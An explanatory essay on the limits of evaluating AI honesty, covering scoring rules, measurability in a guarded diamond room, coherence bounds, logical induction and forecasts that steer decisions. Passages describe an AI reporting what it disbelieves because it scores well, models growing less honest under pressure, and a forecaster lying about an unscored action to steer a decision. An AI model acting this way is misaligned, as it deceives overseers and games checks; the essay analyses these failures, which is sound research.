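# Which Propositions an AI Can Be Scored On, and the Limits of Evaluation

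## Propositions, events and scores

People train or test an AI system for accuracy by asking it questions and comparing its answers with the correct ones. This works for questions about tomorrow's rainfall or the capital of a country, but not for questions whose answers nobody can find out, or that nobody thinks to ask. These gaps matter because an AI system may have information about its surroundings that its developers lack. One problem in AI safety is how far good scores on checkable questions constrain a system's other answers. The tools for studying it come mostly from probability theory, statistics and the philosophy of knowledge.

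A proposition is scored if somebody asks the AI about it and later resolves it, so that the AI's answer receives a reward or a loss. All other propositions are unscored, either because nobody asks the AI about them or because nobody resolves them.

### A room with a diamond and a camera

Suppose a guarded room holds a diamond on a pedestal, and a camera films the pedestal. The evaluator, the person or mechanism that grades the AI's answers, sees only the footage. The evaluator can check "the camera shows the diamond" by looking at the screen, but "the diamond is there" is harder to check because a thief may have taped a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. This example simplifies a thought experiment that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published in 2021.

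Two yes-or-no facts make four possible worlds:

| World | Diamond there? | Camera shows it? | How it might come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | nothing unusual |
| 2 | yes | no | a cloth has fallen over the lens |
| 3 | no | yes | a thief left a photograph |
| 4 | no | no | a thief took the stone in plain view |

An event is a set of possible worlds. A proposition is a claim that is either true or false. It can stand for the set of worlds in which it is true, and propositions and events are then interchangeable. For example, "the camera shows the diamond" is the event {1, 3}, and "the diamond is there" is the event {1, 2}. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that writers use both words for whatever is assigned a probability, and that the mathematics is the same either way.

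Events can be combined with "not", "and" and "or", just as statements can. "Not" gives the worlds outside an event, "and" gives the worlds in both events, and "or" gives the worlds in at least one of them. An algebra of events is a collection closed under these operations, meaning that applying them to its members always gives another member. The four worlds form sixteen events, including the empty one. A probability function assigns each event a number from 0 to 1 and assigns 1 to the set of all worlds. If two events do not overlap, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. For example, if worlds 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.90, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.01, the probability that the camera shows the diamond is 0.95 and the probability that the diamond is there is 0.94.

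Worlds 1 and 3 look the same on the evaluator's screen, and so do worlds 2 and 4. The footage therefore divides the worlds into two cells, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. A division with no overlaps and nothing left out is called a partition. The game theorist Robert Aumann uses partitions to represent knowledge in *Interactive Epistemology* (1995), where the cell containing the actual world consists of every world that a person cannot tell apart from it. An event is measurable for an evaluator if the evaluator can always determine from observation whether it is true, which is possible exactly when the event consists of whole cells. Only four of the sixteen events are measurable from the footage: {1, 3}, {2, 4}, and two trivial events, the set of all worlds and the empty set. "The diamond is there" is true in one world from each cell, so the footage cannot settle it.

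If an honest guard opens the door, touches the stone and phones the evaluator, the footage and the guard's report together shrink each cell to a single world, and all sixteen events become measurable. The footage alone gave a coarser partition, with fewer and larger cells. Measurability therefore depends on who is looking, with what instruments, and when. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make a similar distinction between observable variables and latent ones, which are facts that the party asking cannot observe directly. Their historical example is Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had observed it until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from its calculated position.

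### Scoring a probability

Say the evaluator asks how probable it is that the camera will show the diamond at noon tomorrow, and the AI reports a probability p. At noon the evaluator looks, and writes y = 1 if the diamond is on the screen and y = 0 if not. A scoring rule is a function that turns the report and the outcome into a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat the number as a penalty, so that lower is better; part of the literature uses the opposite sign. Two rules dominate:

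Brier score: (p − y)²

Logarithmic score: −ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

A report of 0.8 receives a Brier penalty of 0.04 if the diamond appears and 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic penalties for the same report are 0.22 and 1.61. The Brier score originated in weather forecasting in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

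Why can't a forecaster play it? Let q be the forecaster's real probability and p the one it reports. The penalty it expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so any report above or below q raises the expected penalty. With q = 0.8, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.16. Reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.17, reporting 1 raises it to 0.20, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25. The expected penalty under the logarithmic score is also lowest at p = q, but it is infinite for a report of 1 if the forecaster sees any chance of being wrong.

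A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Many tests use zero–one loss, which marks an answer right or wrong according to which side of one half the probability falls on. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives this loss as the standard example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster with a real probability of 0.8 expects the same penalty, 0.2, whether it reports 0.51, 0.8 or 0.99, so the honest report is only one of many that score best.

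Improper rules do worse, even when there is a sensible reason for them. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, considers a rule that penalises a forecaster more for probability placed on outcomes further from the true one. David gives a student probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 of getting an A, a B or a C. Under this rule he can lower his expected penalty by moving to 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306, though he has learned nothing new about the student. He can then lower it again by moving from there, and after 442 such steps he stops at a probability of about 0.83 for a B. Douven thinks this is tolerable for some purposes, but it is a clear fault in a rule meant to elicit someone's real probabilities.

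Strictly proper rules also differ from one another when a question has more than two possible answers. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability assigned to the true answer, while the Brier score, summed or averaged over the cells of a partition, also depends on the probabilities assigned to the other answers. In another of Douven's examples, two colleagues each give 0.4 to the candidate who wins an election. One gives the two losers 0.3 each, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Their logarithmic scores are equal, but the even split gets a better average Brier score, 0.18 against 0.21.

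All of this assumes that the forecaster tries to minimise its expected penalty and that the evaluator learns y. For "the diamond is there", the evaluator never learns y. The evaluator could use a best guess instead, but then the AI's score depends on the event "the evaluator will judge that the diamond is there", which is true in a different set of worlds.

### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

Answers are accurate to the extent that they are close to the truth, and honest to the extent that they match what the system itself takes to be true or probable. A set of answers is calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, a share p turn out true. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes a program that plots the share of users' predictions that were correct against the probability they stated.

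An AI can lack any one of honesty, calibration and accuracy while having the other two. Suppose the owner lends the diamond to a museum on fifty days out of a hundred, and a guard keeps a record of where it is, so the AI's reports can be checked. An AI that has no idea which days are which believes every morning that the probability of a loan is 0.5, and reports 0.5. It is honest and perfectly calibrated but not accurate, since its Brier score is 0.25 every day, the same as anyone could get without knowing where the diamond was.

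Suppose the AI now has the owner's loan schedule, which happens to be right on all hundred days. The AI thinks the schedule is out of date, but repeats it as certain because doing so has always earned a good score. Its reports are perfectly accurate and calibrated but dishonest, and comparing them with the guard's record would not reveal the dishonesty.

Or suppose the AI gives the schedule a 90% chance of being right each day and reports that probability. It is honest and its penalty is only 0.01 a day, but it is miscalibrated, because the things it calls 90% likely happen every time. The miscalibration must be small when the penalty is this small, because a perfectly accurate forecaster cannot be miscalibrated.

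Real systems can also be accurate without being honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave language models a reason to state something false, asked about the same fact in neutral terms, and compared the two answers. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). Their method uses the true answer only to score accuracy. It scores honesty by comparing two of the model's own answers, so in principle it can test honesty on propositions whose truth nobody knows, though it still requires some way to tell what the model believes.

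### What a model believes

A language model's "belief" can mean either the probability it reports when asked or a state inside the network that carries the model's assessment and steers its other outputs. Ren and colleagues rely on reports, and say that a model believes what it answers consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Friedl and colleagues rely on the internal state, and call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. The second meaning is closer to what people want from honesty, but it is harder to apply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that researchers can determine what a system takes to be true only in some cases, and that in the others honesty is "operationally undefined".

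A scoring rule assigns a score to what an AI reports. If a belief were nothing more than a report, no single answer could be dishonest, and one could ask only that the AI's answers be consistent with each other.

A third number, which every language model computes, is the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When asked whether the diamond is there, it may put 0.97 on "yes", but Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that such a number is usually not the strength of a belief. Their example is a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model trained to give correct answers should give "heads" a probability near 1, because heads is the likelier side. A model that imitates text won't match the coin's bias either, since it will favour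 "heads" partly because writers do. Different wordings also split the probability of a single event, as with "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". Text is also a skewed sample of the world. Language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom bother to write that a banana is yellow.

The first stage of a language model's training uses a strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score on the next token. But it scores the proposition "this text continues with *yes*", not "the diamond is there". The two probabilities agree if the text consists entirely of faithful reports by people who saw the outcome, but little text does. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write its probability as part of the answer. They concede that these stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, though better calibrated than those taken from tokens. A stated probability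 is at least about the right event, but whether it also matches a state inside the model is a separate question.

### Why a proposition goes unscored

The diamond illustrates the most familiar reason, a hidden state, where the fact exists now but the evaluator's instruments do not detect it. Friedl and colleagues use a more everyday example, an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports do not include sunshine, because nobody measured it. The AI may be able to infer the sunshine quite well from the other measurements, but its developers have nothing to grade the inference against.

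A proposition's resolution date can be too far off for scoring even when the instruments are adequate. For example, a particular radium atom has a roughly 0.0004 chance of decaying each year, so the claim that it will decay within 10,000 years is about 98% likely to be true. The claim can be scored as true as soon as the atom decays, but it can be scored as false only after the full 10,000 years. Until then, an evaluator who scores only resolved claims of this kind will find that all of them are true.

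Waiting does not make it possible to score a claim about an action nobody took. "If the guards had moved the diamond to a bank on Monday, nobody would have stolen it" may be good advice in hindsight, but the guards left the diamond where it was, and no later observation shows what would have happened at the bank.

Other propositions lack an agreed meaning. Two careful evaluators with complete information could give opposite grades to the claim that the diamond is "safe" when the thief has a key but has not yet used it. Ren and colleagues kept subjective and widely debated claims out of their benchmark for similar reasons. Friedl and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the AI and its developers share a language and a list of variables, but they acknowledge that an advanced system might use concepts so different from human ones that a human question matches none of them.

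A more ordinary obstacle is that checking a proposition can take too much time or money. Whether a program contains a subtle fault may depend only on its text, all of which the engineer can read, but the engineer still misses the fault or would need a month to find it. More money or better tools can make it possible to score such a proposition, but not the one about the bank on Monday.

Finally, a proposition may be easy to settle but go unscored because nobody asks about it. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies surveys in which fatigue, privacy and expense limit the number of questions, so the other answers have to be predicted. A forecaster still has a reason to prepare an honest answer to a question that might come up, since it carries an expected penalty, but has no such reason if the forecaster knows the question will never come up. There are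 a great many questions of this second kind. Two yes-or-no facts about the room made sixteen events, but ten such facts make 1,024 possible worlds, and the number of events over those worlds has 309 digits.

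## What a score on some events fixes about the others

### Two predictors with the same score

In the guarded room, suppose the evaluator scores one proposition a day, "the camera shows the diamond". Two predictors each hold a probability for all four worlds:

| World | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown and present | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Shown and absent | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Not shown and present | 0.02 | 0.02 |
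| Not shown and absent | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Both predictors give 0.90 to "shown", but predictor 1 gives 0.87 to "the diamond is there" and predictor 2 gives it 0.07. Predictor 1 treats the footage as nearly always genuine, while predictor 2 assigns a high probability to a thief having left a photograph.

The evaluator computes each penalty from the report on "shown" and from what appears on the screen, which are the same for both predictors. Both get a Brier penalty of 0.01 when the diamond is on the screen and 0.81 when it is not. They tie in every possible world, including those in which one of them is badly wrong about the diamond, so a longer record would not separate them. A strictly proper rule doesn't help either, because both may already be honest. It makes 0.90 the best report for a predictor whose real probability of "shown" is 0.90, and both predictors have that probability.

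If two predictors give the same probabilities to every scored event, any scoring rule that uses only those probabilities and the outcomes gives them the same total. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to ask about other events or use a different method. Training may still be more likely to produce one than the other because of how the network is initialized and what it can easily represent, but not because their scores differ.

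### The part of the loss inside the cells

How much can go wrong without affecting the score? Imagine a better-placed evaluator who learns which of the four worlds is actual and applies the logarithmic score to the probability Q(w) that the predictor gave to that world. The probability of a world is the probability of its cell times the probability of the world given the cell, so the penalty is a sum of two terms:

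−ln Q(w) = −ln Q(cell) − ln Q(w | cell)

The footage is enough to compute the first term on the right. Computing the other takes someone who can open the door.

The same split holds on average. If P is the right set of probabilities, the relative entropy D(P‖Q) is the extra logarithmic penalty that a predictor using Q should expect compared with one using P. Its chain rule is

D(P‖Q) = D(P‖Q over the cells) + Σ P(c) · D(P‖Q within cell c),

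where the sum runs over the cells. A score based on the footage contains only the term for the cells. Suppose predictor 1 is right. The expected penalties, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are then as follows. The last row is for a predictor that knows nothing and gives each world 0.25:

| | Scored part | Part inside the cells | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 0.325 | 0.243 | 0.568 |
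| Predictor 2 | 0.325 | 2.510 | 2.835 |
| Know-nothing predictor | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

The full penalties of predictors 1 and 2 differ by about 2.27 nats, all of it from the cell where the camera shows the diamond. The difference there is 0.85 ln(0.85/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.85), or 0.80 ln 17. Predictor 2's full penalty is about twice that of the uninformed predictor, but its penalty on the scored part is only about half as large. An evaluator who ranked the three by their scores would therefore tie predictor 2 with predictor 1 for first place and put the uninformed predictor well behind, even though the uninformed predictor is much less wrong about the diamond than predictor 2.

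If predictor 2 is right instead and the thief has come, predictor 1 loses the same 2.27 nats, so their recorded scores are no reason to trust one over the other. With a report from an honest guard inside the room, the hidden part of the penalty would be scored too.

### How far coherence carries

Scored answers sometimes limit the unscored ones. The basic result is due to Bruno de Finetti, who treated a probability as a price. Someone who gives an event 0.9 is willing to buy or sell, for 0.9, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A set of probabilities is coherent if it allows no Dutch book, which is a combination of such bets that loses money in every possible world. For example, someone who gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation will pay 1.20 for two tickets that together pay 1. *Constructive Probability* (Albanese, 2026) restates de Finetti's result that, on an algebra of events,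 prices are coherent if and only if they extend to a finitely additive probability, meaning one that obeys the addition rule for events that do not overlap.

De Finetti's fundamental theorem of probability describes how coherent probabilities for finitely many events constrain the probability of one more event. As Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) state it in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, either the earlier probabilities leave only one coherent value for the new event, or any value in some closed interval is coherent. The lower end of the interval is the highest price of any combination of bets on the earlier events that never pays more than a ticket worth 1 if the new event occurs and 0 otherwise. The upper end is the lowest price of any combination that never pays less than that ticket.

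Say the evaluator scores "the camera shows the diamond", which the predictor puts at 0.9, and "the alarm stays silent", which it puts at 0.8, but never asks whether both will happen. Write t for the probability of both. The two scored numbers then fix the rest of the table:

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Shown and silent | t |
| Shown and ringing | 0.9 − t |
| Not shown and silent | 0.8 − t |
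| Not shown and ringing | t − 0.7 |

If two events have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the probability t that both happen can coherently take any value from 0.7 to 0.8, and no other, because no probability can be negative. A betting argument also gives the lower bound. Suppose someone buys a ticket on each event for a total of 1.7 and receives 1 in exchange for a promise to pay out 1 whatever happens. The net price is 0.7. This package pays 1 if both events happen, 0 if only one does and −1 if neither does. It never pays more than a ticket on both events happening, so that ticket must be worth at least 0.7. If the events were independent, t would be 0.72, but the two separate scores give no reason to assume independence.

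These limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For n events, the probability that all of them happen is at most the smallest of their probabilities and at least their sum minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, prove that these bounds cannot be tightened when the events are logically independent, meaning that every combination of true and false is possible. Their proof also covers conditional events. The interval widens quickly as n grows. A predictor with an excellent record on each of ten steps in a plan may give each step a probability of 0.9 and still coherently give the whole plan any probability from 0 to 0.9.

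At the other extreme, some events have only one coherent value. If the evaluator also scores the conjunction and the predictor gives it 0.74, then "shown or silent" must be 0.96 and "exactly one of the two" must be 0.22, because both can be calculated by adding and subtracting the three scored numbers.

The scores constrain "the diamond is there" much less than they constrain the conjunction. The diamond could be present or absent under each of the four combinations of what the camera shows and whether the alarm sounds, so the claim is logically independent of both. A coherent predictor can put all of the probability of each combination on "present", or none of it, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. Caprio and Seidenfeld call a restriction of this kind "illusory". An evaluator could narrow the interval by ruling out some of the worlds. If no photograph could fool this camera, any world in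 which the diamond is shown but absent would be ruled out, and a predictor that gives 0.90 to "shown" would have to give at least 0.90 to "present". But the evaluator would need knowledge about cameras to do this, and can't get it from any number of scores on the footage.

Forecasts of individual events can leave forecasts of the form "if this, then that" just as unconstrained. Caprio and Seidenfeld consider two tosses of a fair coin, where one toss may affect the other. Each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the probability of two heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the probability of heads on the second toss given heads on the first can be anything from 0 to 1. An evaluator who collects both forecasts in advance and scores them separately learns nothing about what the forecaster thinks one toss implies for the other.

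De Finetti did not say how to choose a value within the interval, and seems to have expected people to think until they had one. Later writers have proposed rules for choosing, but any such rule adds something that the scores did not contain. A well-known one, from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, is to choose the most spread-out probabilities that fit the constraints. With "shown" at 0.90, this splits each cell evenly and gives a probability of 0.5 that the diamond is present. But if someone lists "a photograph" and "a hologram" as two different worlds, "present" gets only a third of the first cell, and the diamond's probability falls to 0.35.

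The intervals also apply when an evaluator asks about one event at a time. Pelessoni and Vicig (2009) explain in *Williams Coherence and Beyond* that coherent probabilities always extend to any larger collection of events, usually in more than one way. Each new answer narrows the range of coherent answers to later questions. Once predictor 1 has given 0.87 to "present", its probability for "shown and present" must lie between 0.77 and 0.87. For predictor 2, which gave 0.07, the range is 0 to 0.07. Their answers, 0.85 and 0.05, fall within these ranges, so the evaluator would find no contradiction in either predictor.

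### Predictors that are not coherent

All these intervals assume that the predictor's answers are coherent. A program is coherent by construction if it stores a probability for each world and answers every question by adding up the probabilities of the worlds in which the proposition is true. This makes it much easier to evaluate. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 worlds, and because their probabilities must add up to 1, any 1,023 of them determine the last. If an evaluator could find out the probabilities the program actually assigns to 1,023 well-chosen events, the evaluator could calculate all its other answers.

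A neural network that answers questions in words need not give coherent probabilities. It computes each answer from the wording of the question, and nothing in its design stops it from giving "A and B" a higher probability than "A". If it gives two scored events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it can still give their conjunction any probability from 0 to 1, whereas a coherent predictor would have to stay between 0.7 and 0.8.

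There is a well-known argument that proper scores punish incoherence. De Finetti showed that if someone's forecasts are incoherent, there is a rival set of forecasts with a lower total squared penalty in every possible world. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013), in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, extend this to a wide class of strictly proper rules. For example, a predictor gives 0.9 to A, 0.8 to B and 0.5 to "A and B", which is below the permitted range. A rival gives 0.833, 0.733 and 0.567. If the evaluator scores all three answers, the total Brier penalties are:

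| What happens | Incoherent predictor | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.300 | 0.287 |
| A only | 0.900 | 0.887 |
| B only | 1.100 | 1.087 |
| Neither | 1.700 | 1.553 |

The rival scores better in every row, so the incoherent predictor would do better with the rival's numbers whatever happens. But this argument works only if the evaluator scores all three answers. If nobody asks about the conjunction, the 0.5 doesn't affect the score. Switching to the rival's numbers would then worsen the expected score of a predictor whose real probabilities for A and B are 0.9 and 0.8, since it would move both scored answers away from them.

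Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked current language models for the probabilities of events built from stock returns, and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical relations to one another. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Their method needs no outcomes, so it also works on questions that nobody can resolve. But it measures only whether the answers are consistent with one another, so Predictor 2 would pass.

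Whether a model's probabilities add up correctly also depends on how the question is put. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gave a model called Jev items to which exactly one of three labels applied, and asked about each label in a separate question. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. When Jev had to choose among the labels in a single question, its probabilities always added up to 1. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged a total of only 0.71 on the separate questions, but that figure comes from its first-token probabilities, which are a doubtful guide to what a model believes.

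Models do better on the rule that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never broke it on 50 English items, while Haiku 4.5 broke it on 5% and Mistral Large on 10%. Models may have learned this rule from textbooks on human reasoning, where it is standard material. All five did much worse on items where the probability should only rise or only fall as a quantity in the question increases. Their estimates reversed direction in 28% to 33% of cases.

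We therefore can't safely calculate a model's forecast for "A and B" from its good record on A and on B separately. Later checks of real forecasters treat contradictions among these forecasts as a warning sign, but a forecaster can score well on A and on B and still give a forecast for "A and B" that contradicts them.

### Questions asked rarely or never

Between questions that the evaluator always scores and questions that the evaluator never scores, there are many that might be scored. Suppose the predictor has to answer a long list of questions before it learns which ones count. The loss it should expect is

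w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

where Lᵢ is the expected penalty on question i if the evaluator scores it, and wᵢ is the chance that the evaluator both asks and resolves it. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest answer minimises each L. If the predictor can choose each answer separately, honesty is therefore the best policy on every question whose weight is above zero, even if the weight is one in a million. If the weight is exactly zero, every answer is equally good.

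Random checks can break the tie between the two predictors. Suppose the guard rolls dice each evening, after the AI has given its probability that the diamond is there, and opens the door on one evening in a hundred on average. If predictor 1 is right, predictor 2's expected Brier penalty on a checked evening is higher by (0.87 − 0.07)² = 0.64. Averaged over all evenings, the difference is 0.0064, which is small but still gives predictor 2 the worse expected score. If the evaluator also multiplies each penalty by 100, the expected total is the same as if the guard had opened the door every evening. The total is much noisier, though, because it depends on only a few evenings.

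The predictor must not be able to tell which answers will count. If the guard never works on Sundays and the predictor knows what day it is, its Sunday answers have zero weight, however often the guard opens the door during the week. An answer's weight depends on the chance of a check given everything the predictor knows when it answers, not on the average rate of checking over all questions.

Trouble also arises when the chance of a check depends on the truth. Perhaps the guard opens the door more often when something seems wrong, on 1% of evenings when the diamond is there and 5% when it is missing. Let q be the AI's real probability that the diamond is there, and let r₁ and r₀ be the chances of a check when it is there and when it is not. The expected penalty for a report p is

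q r₁ (1 − p)² + (1 − q) r₀ p²,

which is lowest at p = q r₁ / (q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀). With q = 0.87, the best report is about 0.57. The rule is strictly proper and the guard makes no mistakes, yet an AI that reports its real probability does worse than one that shades it downwards. An evaluator who knows r₁ and r₀ can repair this by dividing each penalty by the chance of the check that produced it.

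This repair is impossible if one of the two chances is zero. So far, the evaluator can resolve the claims about radium atoms only as true, which makes r₀ = 0. The formula then gives a best report of 1, whatever the forecaster believes.

In practice, a tiny weight can also be as bad as none. The argument for honesty assumed that the predictor can choose each answer separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all its answers and can't always get them all right. In an extreme case, a predictor can't tell two questions apart and has to give both the same probability. The right answer is 0.9 for one, which makes up 99% of the scored questions, and 0.1 for the other, which makes up the remaining 1%. The predictor gets the best expected Brier score by giving the weighted average, 0.892. Its answer to the rare question is then almost 0.9 instead of 0.1, even though it has no incentive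 to misreport. A network that is rarely checked on a question may get too little practice to learn the right answer, even though the score rewards it.

Hidden states that no instrument detects have zero weight at any budget, and so do claims about actions that nobody took. However, an evaluator who chose the guards' actions at random could at least score forecasts about each action on the days when the guards took it.

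### Sentences that no proof settles

Some mathematical propositions will never be resolved, for a different reason. If the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic, are consistent, they neither prove nor refute some sentences about whole numbers. A forecaster who is scored only when a proof or refutation from these axioms appears will never get a score on such a sentence.

The definitions used so far are not much help with mathematical truths. If a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, a mathematical truth is the set of all worlds, and a coherent predictor has to give it probability 1 at once, however hard it is to prove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who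 knows a logical fact that a reasoner doesn't know can run a Dutch book against that reasoner.

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the ban on Dutch books. In their model, a market sets a price for every sentence each day, while a slow process of deduction publishes more and more theorems. Traders buy and sell shares in the sentences, and a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On any given day, the possible worlds are all the assignments of "true" and "false" that fit the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all the worlds possible on each, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can run in polynomial time (roughly, in a feasible number of steps) exploits them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such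 prices, though theirs is far too slow to use.

Even for sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute, this criterion requires prices to settle down and the limiting prices to be coherent with one another. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high without knowing whether the sentence was true. To see why the limiting prices must be coherent, suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every world not yet ruled out, so the shares are worth at least $10. No share ever pays out, but the criterion still counts the gain of at least $5. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit it by repeating the purchase.

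This is a stronger requirement than a good score on resolved sentences. A score computed from published proofs would not cover A or B, so a forecaster could price them at 20 and 30 cents forever without penalty. The logical induction criterion forbids this because it calculates the value of holdings in every world not yet ruled out, without waiting to learn which one is actual.

The criterion also rules out certainty about undecided sentences. Suppose a trader with $1 spends 50 cents on a share of such a sentence when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The trader can never lose more than $1. If the price approached zero, the trader would keep collecting shares, each worth $1 in any world where the sentence is true. The axioms never refute the sentence, so such worlds always remain possible, and the trader would exploit the market.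 The limiting price therefore stays above 0, and by a similar argument below 1.

How far the price must stay above 0 depends on how complicated the sentence is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a lower bound of C · 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is a positive constant, the same for all sentences. The upper bound is 1 minus the same quantity. Every ten extra bits make that quantity about a thousand times smaller. For all but the simplest sentences, the bounds therefore allow almost any price between 0 and 1 that is coherent with the other prices, much as de Finetti's theorem did for the diamond.

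The limiting price need not be close to 1 even for a true sentence. One example is "the Peano axioms are consistent", which says that no proof from them, of any length, ends in a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove this. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's price on day n for "there is no contradiction within f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n increases. But its price for the general statement converges to something strictly between 0 and 1, and is not guaranteed to be high. This is because the axioms also fit number systems with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones, in which one of the extras stands for a proof of a contradiction. Published theorems never rule these systems out. So even if the market is right about every limited case it is tested on, those results do not determine how high its price for the general statement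 will be.

The same pattern appears with programs that run forever. If a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove it, the probability assigned to "it halts" stays above zero in the limit, while the probability assigned to "it halts within f(n) steps" goes to zero. *New paper* (2016), a plain-language summary from the authors' employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents this as support for a common view among computer scientists that the impossibility of a general test for halting rarely causes trouble in practice. That seems fair for anyone who only needs to decide whether to keep waiting, but the result doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the program will ever halt.

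In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a method for assigning probabilities should become certain of every true general claim after seeing enough of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up this requirement because no computable method of refining probabilities can meet it and also be coherent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) describes a related obstacle. It shows that, within a standard framework that includes Gaifman's condition, nobody can define in the language of arithmetic, let alone compute, a probability function that gives 1 to every arithmetical truth. Otherwise "has probability 1" would define "is true" for arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. If only the statements that the axioms prove have to get probability 1, such a function can be defined, but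 no program can compute it. A logical inductor avoids this obstacle because it computes only each day's probabilities, not their limit.

The criterion also constrains the prices on any particular day very little. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set every price on day 23 to zero, including the price of 1 + 1 = 2, and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion.

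## Forecasts that change which outcome is seen

When someone uses the AI's forecasts to make a decision, the forecasts influence which of them anyone can check. This doesn't happen with a guard who rolls dice to decide when to open the door, because the guard ignores the forecasts. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, and its owner can either pay a ransom (action A) or search the harbour (action B). The owner asks the AI how likely each action is to recover the diamond, and takes the one with the higher forecast. If the owner pays the ransom, nobody finds out whether a search would have worked, so the forecast for B can't be scored.

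### Steering towards the easy question

Suppose the AI knows that action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. Its score is 1 minus the squared error of its forecast for the action taken, so a higher score is now better.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.91 |

The AI gets a higher expected score by lying about A. An honest forecast of q has an expected score of 1 − q(1 − q), which is higher for B because B is almost certain to fail. The lie is never scored, since the owner never pays the ransom. Only the forecast for B can be checked, and it is honest, so the AI would look well calibrated over a long record of such decisions.

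In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the forecasts fully determine the decision. They also found a rule with a weaker property, quasi-strict properness, which means that the forecaster does best by being honest about the action taken and gains nothing by lying about the others. The rule gives 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure, which is the score above with 1 subtracted for a failure. The expected score of an honest forecast is then q², or 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so the AI no longer gains by steering the owner towards B.

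### Giving every action a chance

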